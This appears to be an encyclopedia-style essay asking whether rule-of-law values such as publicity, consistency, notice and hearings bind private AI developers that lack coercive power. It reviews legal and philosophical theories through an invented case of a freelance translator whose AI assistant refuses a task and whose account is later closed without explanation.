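# Do rule-of-law values bind private AI developers that have no coercive authority?

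## What are rule-of-law values, and what would it mean for them to bind an AI developer?

The rule of law, or legality, is the ideal that people who hold power over others should exercise it through established public rules and not at their own pleasure. Ancient Greek philosophers asked whether it was better to live under the best man or the best laws, and in the seventeenth century John Locke contrasted "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without answering to the people it affects or to anyone on their behalf. Locke worried above all that such power was unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes the basic demand as requiring people in authority to act within well-established public norms instead of deciding ad hoc, on their own preferences or ideologies.

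The rule of law concerns how a government governs more than what it aims to do. A cruel statute can meet every formal requirement, so some theorists want the rule of law to include respect for human rights. Others, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, keep the definition narrow. They compare legality to the sharpness of a knife, a virtue that serves good and bad purposes alike. The narrow version suits a question about AI companies because people who disagree strongly about what an assistant should refuse to do can still agree on whether the company announced its rules and followed them.

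### The principles

Most modern lists of what legality requires go back to *The Morality of Law* (1964), in which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight different ways. The opposite of each failure is a formal principle, meaning a requirement about the form of rules. A parking ban in a small town can illustrate all eight principles.

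1. Generality: the ban covers every driver on the street, not just the neighbour whom the mayor dislikes.
2. Publicity: the town puts up a sign.
3. Prospectivity: a ban that starts in June brings nobody a fine for parking in May.
4. Clarity: a driver can tell from the sign which hours the ban covers.
5. Consistency: no second sign orders drivers to park where the first forbids it.
6. Practicability: drivers get enough time to move their cars.
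7. Stability: the hours do not change every week.
8. Congruence: wardens issue tickets according to the sign, and not according to a private instruction from their chief.

Fuller thought that some tasks of government call for what he named managerial direction, where someone in charge adjusts arrangements as circumstances change, rather than for general rules. At first sight, a company that revises its own product every few weeks looks more like such a manager than a legislature.

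Fuller's list covers the rules but leaves out nearly everything about the hearing at which someone applies them. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, calls this a serious omission. He points out that when lawyers for the Guantanamo Bay detainees appealed to the rule of law, they mainly wanted a tribunal that would listen to their clients, and cared less about how the rules were drafted. He therefore adds ten procedural requirements that a government must meet before it imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the rules mean, reasons that respond to those arguments, and some right of appeal. Without the courtroom detail, these requirements reduce to notice, a hearing, reasons, and an impartial decision-maker or an appeal.

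One reason to value the rule of law for its own sake is that it helps people plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a person who knows the rules in advance can use them for her own purposes, much as she uses a law of nature, without depending on anybody's will. A second reason is dignity. Fuller wrote that judging people by secret or retroactive rules conveys indifference to their "powers of self-determination". Waldron extends the point to procedure, arguing that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house because the person has a point of view on the matter. A third reason is protection from arbitrary power, since rules that bind the ruler as well as the ruled somewhat reduce the imbalance between them.

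These reasons do not always favour the same arrangements. A landlord who announces a harsh rule and applies it mechanically lets tenants plan but gives them no say. Hearings let people argue about what a rule means, which makes outcomes harder to predict. Waldron regards this tension as largely unavoidable.

### Where a developer makes and applies rules

An AI developer here means a company that trains a model and offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. It makes or applies rules for its users in four places.

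The most familiar is the contract, which consists of the terms of service that a user accepts and a usage policy, the developer's published list of what users may not do with its models. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke the terms or the usage policies, that the law requires it, or that the user's activity "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. That last ground is broad, and OpenAI itself decides, at least in the first instance, whether it applies. Legal systems also use open standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, but there a court has the final word on what is reasonable. OpenAI can also rewrite the terms. It promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage the user, but all other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

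A behaviour specification is a developer's document on how its model should act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults, and users and businesses that build on the model can override some of the defaults. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI compares the document's role to that of a written constitution together with case law, and concedes that its models do not yet fully follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses the text in training. Anthropic writes mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for human readers.

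Laws generally set out what citizens must do and how officials should respond when citizens do not comply. A behaviour specification is mostly the second kind of rule, with the model in the official's position. It is like a tax inspector's manual, which instructs the inspector but affects the taxpayer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) develops the parallel for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation, the model's judgement of whether an answer satisfies them corresponds to adjudication, and the training that follows corresponds to enforcement. The paper finds no equivalent of appellate review. A model that has to minimise harm might therefore count only physical injury in one case and include damage to a reputation in the next,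 with nothing in the process to settle which reading is right.

Automated filters, which are separate programs from the model, scan what a user types or what the model answers and block some of it. Other systems flag accounts or close them. Developers use these systems to apply their rules to particular people, and outsiders see less of this than of any other part of the process. OpenAI describes monitoring and policy enforcement as layers of the product separate from the model that the Spec describes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls the decisions behind specifications and safety filters often opaque. The penalty can also reach beyond the assistant. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Google's policy for its Gemini models as allowing the company to terminate a user's whole Google Account for severe or repeated violations.

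Developers also change their models and withdraw old ones. In January 2026 OpenAI inadvertently reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and it restored the setting on 4 February. It periodically adjusts its default thinking times based on experiments. The 30 days' notice in its consumer terms covers changes to the terms but not changes like these. OpenAI does promise advance notice and a refund of prepaid fees if it discontinues a service. It also promises to notify business customers of any update that materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then end the contract.

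A software update can work like a rule. When an update makes a model refuse requests it used to fulfill, the user is in the same position as if the company had added a prohibition to its usage policy, except that she has no written rule to consult. Many updates are not rules, however. One that only makes answers slower or faster, for example, just changes the product.

### The translator

An invented case shows how these places connect. A freelance translator works from Portuguese into English, mostly for law firms. She writes her first drafts with an AI assistant, and her account holds her glossaries and two years of past jobs. One Tuesday the assistant refuses to translate a witness statement about a stabbing, though on Monday it translated another statement from the same case without comment. She rewords the request, splits the text into short pieces and gets some of it translated. A week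 later she cannot log in because an automated system has closed her account. The company has sent her no explanation.

Which principle the refusal violates depends on its cause, which she cannot find out. If the company tightened a rule overnight without telling anyone, it failed on publicity, and if it does this often, on stability too. If the rule is the same but a new version of the model applies it more strictly, the problem is clarity, or congruence between the rule as written and as applied. If the model answers similar requests differently on different days, that would come closest to Rex's first failure, which was to have no rules and decide every case as it arose.

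The refusal does not violate every principle on the list. It is consistent with prospectivity, since nobody has penalised her for what she did on Monday. The procedural principles barely apply either. Waldron reserves them for penalties, stigma and serious losses, and it would be absurd to hold a tribunal for every paragraph an assistant declines to translate. Still, a short, accurate reason would have helped her a good deal and might have prevented what came next.

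The closure, by contrast, deprived her of a working tool and her records, a serious loss for someone who makes her living from such jobs, and she was given no notice, hearing or reasons. If she can appeal only to the company's own support staff, the company is judge in its own cause. The closure may also violate formal principles. If the system closed her account over statements she had translated before the rule changed, that was retroactive punishment. If it treated her rewording on Tuesday as an attempt to get around a safeguard, which OpenAI, for example, forbids, her honest attempt to cope with an unexplained rule became evidence against her, and a five-minute hearing could have cleared that up.

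### Three meanings of "bind"

To say that rule-of-law values bind the company in this story could mean any of three things.

"Bind" could mean that the company has a moral reason to comply. On this reading, it ought to tell the translator why it closed her account and listen to her reply, even if nobody can force it to. Arguments about planning, dignity and arbitrary power bear directly on this claim, and no statute could settle it.

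Saying that rule-of-law values bind an AI developer could mean that the state has a reason to make the company comply. A moral duty alone doesn't establish this. A legal duty to give reasons costs money, which a small developer may not have, and it may teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. It also gives officials some leverage over the assistants that people consult. Many moral duties are not legally enforced for similar reasons. For example, people ought to keep their promises to friends, but few would want courts to enforce every one.

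It could also mean that the law already requires compliance. That depends on statutes, contracts and judgments, which vary from place to place. OpenAI has separate terms for users who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so a translator in Lisbon and a translator in Boston have different contracts with the same company. Legal duties don't always carry much moral weight, and some strong moral claims have no basis in law.

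The answer may differ for each. Someone could consistently hold that the company owes the translator an explanation, that legislators should not have regulated the matter, and that the law where she lives entitles her to an explanation.

### Three differences from a state

Every principle on these lists began as a demand on governments, and it is disputed whether the rule of law applies to private power at all. A café violates no principle of legality when it drops a dish from its menu overnight, and it may turn a customer away without a hearing. A developer can argue on three grounds that it is in the same position as the café. First, it has no state authority. It cannot jail the translator, tax her or take her house, and the worst it can do is stop serving her. Second, she can leave, since OpenAI expressly allows its users to stop at any time and competitors offer assistants that translate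 Portuguese. Third, by using the service she consented to its terms, including the one under which the company closed her account.

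## Does the rule of law apply only to states?

If the rule of law is an ideal only for governments, a developer hardly needs the comparison with the café. It could close the translator's account on a whim without violating any principle on Fuller's or Waldron's list, though the decision might be wrong for other reasons. Most of the classic writers on the rule of law wrote as if it applied only to governments. A smaller and mostly more recent group argues that an employer, a bank or a software company can violate it too.

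Both camps agree that the translator should be able to sue if the company broke its contract by closing the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes protection against abuses of private as well as public power among the things that legal institutions should offer ordinary people. The camps disagree about closures that the law permits. If the terms allow the company to close any account it thinks might cause harm, and no statute limits that right, they dispute whether the company has violated the rule of law or only treated a customer badly.

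### Coercion, and the dangers of law itself

Much of the modern debate goes back to A. V. Dicey's *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Dicey held that the state may punish people or take their goods only for a clear breach of the law, proved in the ordinary courts. He also held that everyone answers to the same law in the same courts, so a prime minister or tax collector who acts without legal authority is as liable as any private citizen. This principle subjects officials to the liability that private persons already have, so it adds little for a private company. The translator can sue the developer over the contract, as she could sue a printer who ruined her business cards. If the contract allowed the closure, she will lose, and on Dicey's view the rule of law has not been violated.

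Hayek gave a reason for limiting the rule of law to governments. He thought it exists to protect individual freedom, and that a person is free when others do not coerce her. Only the threat of force can stop private people from coercing one another, so a free society reserves that threat for the government. The rule of law requires the government to use the threat only to enforce general rules announced in advance. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek therefore held that the rule of law restricts a government only when it coerces, and that officials who run a public service may use their discretion much as a business manager would.

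A city that offered its residents a free translation assistant could therefore change what the assistant refuses overnight without offending against Hayek's ideal. His line runs between coercion and everything else, and private companies fall on the safe side of it because they normally cannot coerce. (He allowed exceptions, such as the owner of the only spring in an oasis.)

The argument depends on its opening premise, that the rule of law exists for the sake of freedom. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2023), in *Tempering Arbitrary Power*, doubts that a two-thousand-year-old ideal has any single purpose, and asks why it should not serve freedom, order, trust and restraint on power together. Dignity is another possible purpose. The translator objects partly because the company treated her as a rule-breaker without asking for her side of the story, and that objection is no weaker because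 the company could not have jailed her.

Raz reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes his early description of the rule of law as "essentially a negative value", one "designed to minimize the danger created by the law itself". A legal system gives some people enormous power over others, and they can abuse it in ways peculiar to law, for example by punishing an act under a statute that parliament passes a week later. On this view, the rule of law does no good beyond reducing such dangers, so it has nothing to correct where there is no law.

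The company did not literally use law against the translator, since a program changed a setting on a server and no judge or bailiff took part. But law supports the company's power to shut her out. Courts may well uphold the clause letting it close accounts, property law lets it keep her off its machines, and criminal law deters her from breaking in to fetch her glossaries. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in the 1940s that background rules like these give owners much of their bargaining power.

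Raz could reply that the rules in question satisfy the formal principles because they are general, public and knowable in advance. If they leave customers too weak, the fault lies in their content, which his version of the rule of law does not assess. This reply seems sound. Under his early theory, then, the translator has a complaint only if the law that empowers the company is itself secret, retroactive or hopelessly vague, and her complaint is against the state.

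Raz (2018), in *The Law's Own Virtue*, revised this account but kept its focus on arbitrary government. The new version requires government action to manifest an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed. This is harder to apply to a company than the old version. A café owner must obey hygiene rules but may run the café to make money, and the owners of an AI company may also run it for profit.

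### Rules without a state

Lon L. Fuller's theory of law does not require a state. *The Morality of Law* gives his only definition of law, "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", which does not mention courts, force or territory. In a later essay, Fuller explained that he meant "law" to cover the smaller systems of rules in labour unions, professional associations, clubs, churches and universities as well as the legal systems of nations.

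The eight formal principles apply beyond states because they are conditions for successfully governing people by rules. Anyone who tries to govern by rules without meeting them will fail, as Rex did. A university that expels a student under a rule it never published has not guided her conduct, and its lack of coercive force makes no difference.

A usage policy fits Fuller's definition well, because the developer announces what users may not do and acts against those who do it. Fuller distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a manager tells subordinates how to carry out the manager's purposes. Law gives people a framework for pursuing their own. The developer could say that it is a manager rather than a legislator, but the translator works for her clients, and she reads the usage policy to learn what she may do for her own purposes. That puts her closer to a citizen than to an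 employee. Much of the behaviour specification looks different, because instructions about how long the model's answers should be, or how warmly it should greet people, direct the company's own product and don't subject anyone's conduct to a rule.

Fuller compared his principles to the rules of carpentry that a builder must respect if the house is to stay up. But a bad carpenter has not necessarily wronged anyone, so Fuller relied on reciprocity between ruler and ruled to explain why bad rule-making is a wrong. A government that asks people to follow its rules implies that these are the rules it will apply to them. This reasoning extends fairly easily to the translator. The company asked her to follow its policy, she tried to, and it then closed her account for something that the policy, as far as she could tell, allowed.

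The argument has a gap, though, because it applies only to those who have undertaken to govern by rules. A developer that published no policy and dropped customers whenever it liked would have given no assurance to break. The translator would be worse off with such a company, yet on Fuller's reasoning she would have less to complain about. Anyone who thinks she has more to complain about needs a theory that begins from the company's power over her.

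### Arbitrary power, whoever holds it

The legal theorist Martin Krygier starts by asking what problem the rule of law is meant to solve, and answers that it is arbitrary power. Since such power does harm in private hands as well as public ones, he concludes that the ideal extends to every person or institution with enough power to do serious harm. In *The ideal of the rule of law and private power*, Krygier (2023) adds that private bodies are also part of the remedy, because law can't work without support from outside it. In *Towards Tempered Power*, an interview with Kipp (2026), he argues that tempering power also requires looking beyond the rule of law.

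Krygier identifies several marks of arbitrary power: its holder faces no regular accountability, the people it affects cannot predict its use, and they get no chance to question it or be heard. The closure of the translator's account has all of them. Tuesday's refusal was just as unpredictable, but she lost only an afternoon, so it presumably falls outside Krygier's concern with serious harm.

Krygier's inference has a weak point, because arbitrary power could be the same evil wherever it occurs even if public rules and hearings suit only one setting. He seems to accept something like this, since he also wants other means of tempering power. His argument gives good grounds for saying that the translator's situation is the kind that worries defenders of the rule of law, but it does not settle whether their usual remedies suit that situation.

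In *Law's Rule* (2022), the philosopher Gerald Postema builds on Krygier by explaining more fully what power is. He is chiefly concerned with a lasting ability, rooted in social relations, to influence the actions of people who depend heavily on whoever holds it. This power need not involve force. Tamanaha reports that Postema counts as governing power any public or private power to order people about and impose sanctions on them, including dismissal and the loss of a benefit. Closing a user's account easily fits among these sanctions.

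For Postema, power is arbitrary when only the holder's point of view counts and the holder answers to nobody for its use. A company that always closed an account after three automated warnings, without listening to anyone, would be predictable but still arbitrary. Discretion is acceptable as long as someone can call its holder to account. Postema also holds that power raises a concern before anyone uses it. The translator may have turned down work on a murder trial in the spring because she was afraid of setting off the filter. If so, she lost that work because of the company's power, even though her account was in good order.

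This rests on a value that Postema calls membership, the standing of people who belong to a political community as peers, none of them at another's mercy. Membership fits a citizen and an official of the same country better than it fits a translator in Lisbon and a company in San Francisco, which don't obviously belong to one political community. Tamanaha raises the same difficulty about Postema's attempt to extend his theory to international law. Postema could say that the translator is a member of the Portuguese community and that Portugal owes her protection from powerful outsiders, but then the duty falls on Portugal rather than the company.

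The legal scholar Julian Sempill asks how private power came to be exempt from the rule of law. He calls the assumption that the rule of law concerns only the state the "state axiom", and finds it in Locke. Locke taught that a free person has good reason to refuse consent to a power that is likely to become arbitrary, unless law shapes that power to prevent this. He applied this to kings but not to employers, although he knew that employers had the advantage over workers who had no other way to live.

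The exemption lasted into Thurgood Marshall's time on the United States Supreme Court. Sempill quotes him insisting that a government employer must act fairly, while leaving open that a private one might be "free to act capriciously or unreasonably" unless statute or contract prevented it. Sempill objects that this is inconsistent. If a king may not treat subjects as mere instruments because they are his moral equals, the same reason counts against a manager who treats staff that way.

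Sempill usefully limits the idea by distinguishing power over things from power over persons. A car owner's ability to refuse to lend the car is power over a thing. Power over persons lets its holder govern substantial parts of other people's lives by making them comply whether they like it or not. If the translator has three assistants and loses one, the company's power looks like the car owner's. If her glossaries, her speed and therefore her prices all depend on the one that shut her out, the company's power begins to look like an employer's. However, Sempill's conception of the rule of law is substantive, because it requires the powerful to give due weight to the interests of those below them. Someone with a purely formal and procedural conception can therefore adopt only part of it. Still, a company that never hears from the translator is unlikely to have given her interests any weight.

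### Does the wider view ask too much?

In his review of Postema's book, Tamanaha objects to much of this. He thinks society would benefit from legal limits on digital platforms, and he objects only to the claim that the rule of law requires them.

Tamanaha argues that the tradition gives the wider view little support. Plato and Aristotle, whom Postema cites for the core idea, saw no conflict between the rule of law and slavery, and neither Dicey, Fuller nor Hayek claimed that the ideal requires protection for employees. This is the least persuasive of his objections. Slavery is an extreme case of arbitrary power, so writers who overlooked it are poor guides to where the ideal stops. The record is also more mixed than Tamanaha allows. Sempill traces a line of thought from seventeenth-century republicans such as James Harrington and Algernon Sidney to the American historian Henry Adams, who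 wrote in 1870 that the concern was with power "wherever it existed and under whatever name it was known". Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, denied that people were free if their livelihood in industry depended on another's arbitrary will. Tamanaha also holds that historical evidence cannot establish the purpose of the rule of law, which makes it awkward for him to use history to deny that this purpose includes restraining private power.

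Tamanaha's worry about breadth is more serious. If power is the ability to influence people who depend on you, nearly everyone has some. He mentions school bullies, investment funds that squeeze desperate businesses, and parents. The translator has power too, because a law firm that needs a document by nine tomorrow depends on her tonight. She can turn the job down because she dislikes the partner's manner, and it would be absurd to say that she owes the firm a hearing. Postema exempts family life, except in cases of serious abuse, arguing that legal intervention would distort loving relationships, but Tamanaha finds the basis for such exemptions obscure.

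Among the wider theories, Krygier's requires serious harm, Postema's a marked degree of dependence, and Sempill's control over a substantial part of someone's life. The law firm can ring another translator, so none of the three would apply to the translator it uses now. But the theories don't provide a way to measure harm, dependence or control. Nobody in the debate says how much of a person's income has to depend on a tool before its maker controls a substantial part of that person's life, and perhaps nobody could. This leaves a company rather uncertain about whether it owes its users anything.

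Tamanaha's remaining objection is that the rule of law has too little content to settle which protections are enough. When Postema considers employees, he asks whether legal intervention would serve the aims of the rule of law and whether it fits the general principles of political morality. To answer the second question, he turns to theories of property, labour markets and fair bargaining. Tamanaha recalls Raz's warning that anyone who includes this much in the rule of law must "propound a complete social philosophy" to explain it.

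The objection is strong against some of Postema's claims. He argues that the rule of law gives us a reason to condemn radically unequal distributions of economic power, but no list of formal or procedural principles could determine how much inequality is too much. The objection is weaker against modest claims about form and procedure. A duty to tell a user which rule she broke and let her reply before deleting her files is about as definite as most legal duties. The principles don't settle whether she should get an email from a support worker, a review by a senior employee or an outside arbitrator. But courts face the same question when a public authority withdraws a licence or a benefit, and people don't usually conclude that the rule of law is irrelevant to those decisions.

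Tamanaha also appeals to liberty. In law as most people understand it, citizens may do whatever the law does not forbid, while officials may do only what it authorises. If private parties can violate the rule of law by doing things that the law permits, they lose some of their assurance that obeying the law is enough. That loss is embarrassing by rule-of-law standards, because the formal principles are supposed to let people know in advance where they stand.

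### A reason for the state to act

The legal scholar Paul Gowder takes a position between the two camps. He asks which characteristics of states make it important to control them by law, and which private holders of power have taken on some of those characteristics. An armed movement that runs its own courts, as the Taliban did while fighting the Afghan government, is a fairly easy case. Gowder also mentions the coercive misconduct of oil companies in some of the countries where they drill. His approach mostly avoids applying the rule of law too broadly, since a school bully or a fussy translator has little in common with a state. It also means that each kind of company, including AI developers, has to be compared with a state separately.

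Gowder says that where a private body does resemble a state in the relevant ways, there are rule-of-law reasons to demand that the state control it. That is a demand on the state, not a duty that the company owes the translator. Suppose no legislature has acted. If the company owes her a hearing directly, it wrongs her by refusing one. If there is only a reason for state control, her grievance is against the legislature, and the company can truthfully say that it is waiting for instructions. The state could also choose its method. It could require hearings, break up large developers, or make them hand over a departing customer's files in a form that a competitor can read. Either of the last two might reduce the company's power over the translator without ever getting her an answer about the witness statement.

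Gowder leaves some room for criticising the holder of power as well. He points out that a police officer is in a sense a private person to whom the state has given power as a tool of the job, and that people sometimes accuse an officer personally of flouting the rule of law, for example for threatening restaurants with needless health inspections to get free meals. A company that gets its power over others from the law may be open to the same sort of accusation. Gowder goes further in *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint (Up to a Point)*, a chapter about the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions on Facebook posts, where he treats a company's constraints on itself as part of "a kind of platform rule of law".

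*A State in the disguise of a Merchant* (2021), an article on large technology companies, raises the question of how a democratic state can expect to use law to constrain a private power greater than itself. Gowder's reason for state control grows stronger as a company comes to resemble a state, but that control may also become harder to achieve.

### The law that made the company

Lisa Austin, a legal scholar who works on privacy and technology, finds Postema's account of private power valuable but thinks he focuses too much on the people who wield power and too little on the legal structures that create it. She discusses his example from Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which men who come to evict tenant farmers say that the bank is responsible, not them. Postema argues that structures only put people in a position to dominate others, and that the employees and directors who do so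 should answer for it. Austin points out that the law does hold banks responsible as banks. It makes them legal persons and, through company, property and contract law, gives them abilities that no group of individuals would otherwise have.

The translator's case supports her argument. A search for the person who closed the account might lead to an engineer who set a threshold two years ago, a manager who approved it, and a contractor who labelled examples for the filter. None of them would have heard of the translator. Asking why the contract lets one side change the terms, and why nothing obliges the company to return the translator's glossaries, is more useful. Those are features of the law, and a legislature can change them before any engineer sets a threshold.

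Austin's argument also helps with Tamanaha's point about liberty. The freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid makes sense for human beings, who have moral standing whether or not any law recognises it. A corporation, however, exists only because a statute allows it to. Austin sees no reason to give corporations the same standing as citizens, and suggests that they might be allowed to exercise digital power only where the law authorises it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already works somewhat like this, requiring companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data but exempting a private person who keeps a family address book.

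The analogy between states and AI developers is limited. People own and work for corporations, and some developers are small groups of friends renting a server. Few people would start developing a model if they needed legal authority for every change to it. A rule that required authority to close paying customers' accounts, but not to change the model's conversational style, would be much easier to defend.

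Austin also describes an informal check that automation removes. A bank acts through its employees, who can bend an instruction, refuse it or tell a newspaper. In the Canadian case of *R v Spencer*, the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant before a telecommunications company identified the subscriber behind an internet address. Austin explains that when the police question witnesses in a neighbourhood, each neighbour decides openly whether to help, whereas the telecommunications company decides alone and out of sight, so the warrant replaces the informal check that is lost.

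A support worker who looked at the translator's account would have seen two years of court documents and probably guessed what the stabbing was about, but a program closed the account without any such review. By Austin's reasoning, the lack of human review strengthens the case for a formal hearing, even if the company has no more power over its customers than a bank had over its customers fifty years ago.

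### If a developer has no coercive power

Suppose an AI developer cannot coerce anyone. For Dicey and Hayek, the translator still has her rights under the contract and any consumer statute, and the rule of law requires the courts to enforce them fairly, but it requires nothing more of the company. On Hayek's view, it would require little more of a government that offered the same service without compulsion.

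Raz's early theory supports much the same conclusion, though coercion is not his test. The company made no law, so it created none of the dangers that legality exists to reduce. The state made the law of contract and has to keep it public, clear and prospective.

Fuller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A company that governs its users by a published policy should state the policy clearly and apply it as written, even if it has no coercive power. The translator could fairly demand to know which rule she broke, but not that the company have rules at all. A right to argue back would have to rest on Waldron's account.

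Because the company has no coercive power, Krygier, Postema and Sempill would want to know how badly the closure hurt her and how far she depended on the service. If she was working with a competitor's assistant within hours, they have little reason to object. If she lost a month's income, and the company answers to nobody for such decisions, they would say that it held arbitrary power over her, and Postema would look to the law to give her some way to challenge it.

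Gowder's answer depends on whether a body that cannot coerce still shares enough of what makes states dangerous, and for AI assistants that depends on how people use them. If a developer does share enough, a legislature has a rule-of-law reason to intervene, for example with a statute requiring notice before an account closes. Austin would have the legislature examine the clauses and property rights that put the company in this position, whether or not anyone there had behaved badly. Tamanaha could support the same statute as ordinary consumer protection.

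## Do AI developers really lack coercive power?

Dicey and Hayek exempt the company largely because it cannot imprison anyone. But a blackmailer cannot either, and he still coerces his victim. Whether the company coerced the translator depends on how a coercive threat differs from an ordinary refusal to do business.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern accounts start from a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes his view, one person coerces another by credibly announcing, in order to stop her from doing something, that he will make her regret it if she does. She must then refrain, at least partly for that reason. But an ordinary sale has much the same structure. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she pays, and a travel agent tells a customer that she will get no holiday unless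 she pays. The passer-by gets hurt if she refuses, while the customer is no worse off than usual. Philosophers call this point of comparison the baseline, and they distinguish a threat from an offer by whether refusing leaves the person below it.

Nozick saw that "usual" can mean what normally happens or what morality requires. If a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip one beating in return for some service, the proposal is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second. Nozick let the slave's own preference between the two baselines decide. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work, uses the moral baseline and a two-part test. To be coercive, a proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and it must leave her no reasonable choice except to give in.

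On this test, Tuesday's refusal to translate the witness statement was not coercion, because the company wasn't trying to get anything from the translator. If her subscription entitled her to the translation, the company broke a promise, but it didn't threaten her.

A price rise is also normally an offer rather than a threat. A course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, *Coercion* (2026), gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The company does the same if it triples the price of the translator's subscription from next month. But if she has paid for the whole year and it demands more money in March to keep the account open, it is threatening to take away something she has bought.

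The closed account is a harder case. The translator may have no right to future service, but she also lost glossaries that she had written. Suppose the company had said it would delete them unless she let it train models on her clients' documents. That would be a threat by Wertheimer's standard, and a coercive one if she had no copies. In fact the company closed the account without demanding anything, so it may have wronged her without coercing her, like a burglar who empties a flat while the owner is away.

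Long before the closure, though, the company did make a demand in its usage policy that users follow the rules or lose their accounts. That threat has some force for a user whose only copy of two years' work is in her account. She could remove most of that force by spending an afternoon making backups, if the company lets her. If it doesn't, an argument by the philosopher David Zimmerman applies. He imagined an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the offer itself coercive because the employer is blocking the better alternative. Others would say that the coercion lies in stopping the boats. A company that held on to the glossaries and then tripled the price could be accused of coercion on either view.

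The moral baseline also creates a problem for the company's defence. Whether the threat of closure coerces the translator depends on what she is entitled to. If she is entitled to notice and a hearing before she loses her account, a threat to close it without them pushes her below the baseline. But she and the company disagree about whether she has that entitlement. The company can't use the absence of coercion to show that it owes her no hearing, because it has to assume that it owes her none in order to show that it doesn't coerce her.

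Some philosophers avoid the circle by defining coercion without moral terms. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that they want to say a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces a gunman, even though the officer is in the right. One of them, Scott Anderson, defines coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. A developer that polices its users by closing accounts could well fit that definition. But Anderson's definition does not imply that coercion is wrong, so the translator would need a further argument to show that the company owes her anything.

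### The spring in the oasis

Hayek, who confined the rule of law to government coercion, accepted that a private owner can sometimes coerce too. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he holds that coercion requires a threat of harm intended to bring about certain conduct. Ordinary conditions of business don't qualify. A hostess who invites only well-dressed guests coerces nobody, and neither does a famous painter who charges an enormous fee. But Hayek thinks the owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce.

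1. One person controls the whole supply.
2. The others cannot do without it. Hayek's standard is that the service must be crucial to a person's existence or to "the preservation of what I most value".
3. They settled there expecting water at a reasonable price, and that expectation has failed, perhaps because a second spring dried up.
4. The owner uses his position to make them do what he wants.

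Hayek came to rely on something close to the third condition. *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom* objected that his definition counts ordinary bargains as coercion, such as when a host will invite a socially ambitious guest only if the guest washes the silver afterwards. Hayek answered in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* that coercion must also leave a person worse off than he would have been without the coercer's action, which charging a high price for a new service does not do. The oasis is different because people there regard water as something they have a right to count on. Hayek put the only doctor available for an urgent operation in the same class, and admitted that the exact distinction "may be difficult to state". So he, too, made the baseline depend on what people are entitled to expect.

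The translator comes closest to meeting the third condition, because she set her prices and deadlines on the assumption that the assistant would go on working. She does not meet the first, since several companies sell assistants that translate Portuguese, though switching would be troublesome. She does not clearly meet the second either, because she could translate by hand, at perhaps half the speed, and Hayek defined coercion very narrowly. He denied that the only employer willing to hire a worker coerces him, even if the worker's family would otherwise starve. Yet he also wrote there that the manager of a mining town may exercise an "arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a worker he dislikes. The two remarks are consistent only if the manager coerces because he aims to bend a particular man to his will. An article published by the Mises Institute, which shares Hayek's libertarian leanings,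 rejects the mining-town exception on the ground that miners came freely and may leave.

The usage policy meets the fourth condition because it is meant to make the translator avoid certain conduct. As far as she knows, the closure does not meet it, because it was not meant to make her do anything. Hayek says that such a harm affects freedom no differently from a fire or a flood.

No assistant sold to the general public seems to meet all four conditions, but one could come to meet them in a particular trade. If the courts in the translator's country accepted documents only through one company's system, that company would control the whole supply of something she needs to work, and it could demand a lot from her before she would leave the profession.

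Where a monopolist might gain coercive power, Hayek would require the monopolist to treat all customers alike, and he remarks that people learned to curb the coercive power of the state by the same principle. This is generality, the first item on Fuller's list, applied to a private business. Hayek had prices and discrimination in mind and did not propose procedures such as hearings. But even on his strict view, a private company is exempt from rule-of-law principles only as long as it cannot coerce.

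### The law that guards the server

Robert Hale thought the contrast between a coercive state and a free market rested on a mistake. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviewed a book by an economist who wanted government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Hale returned to the theme in 1943.

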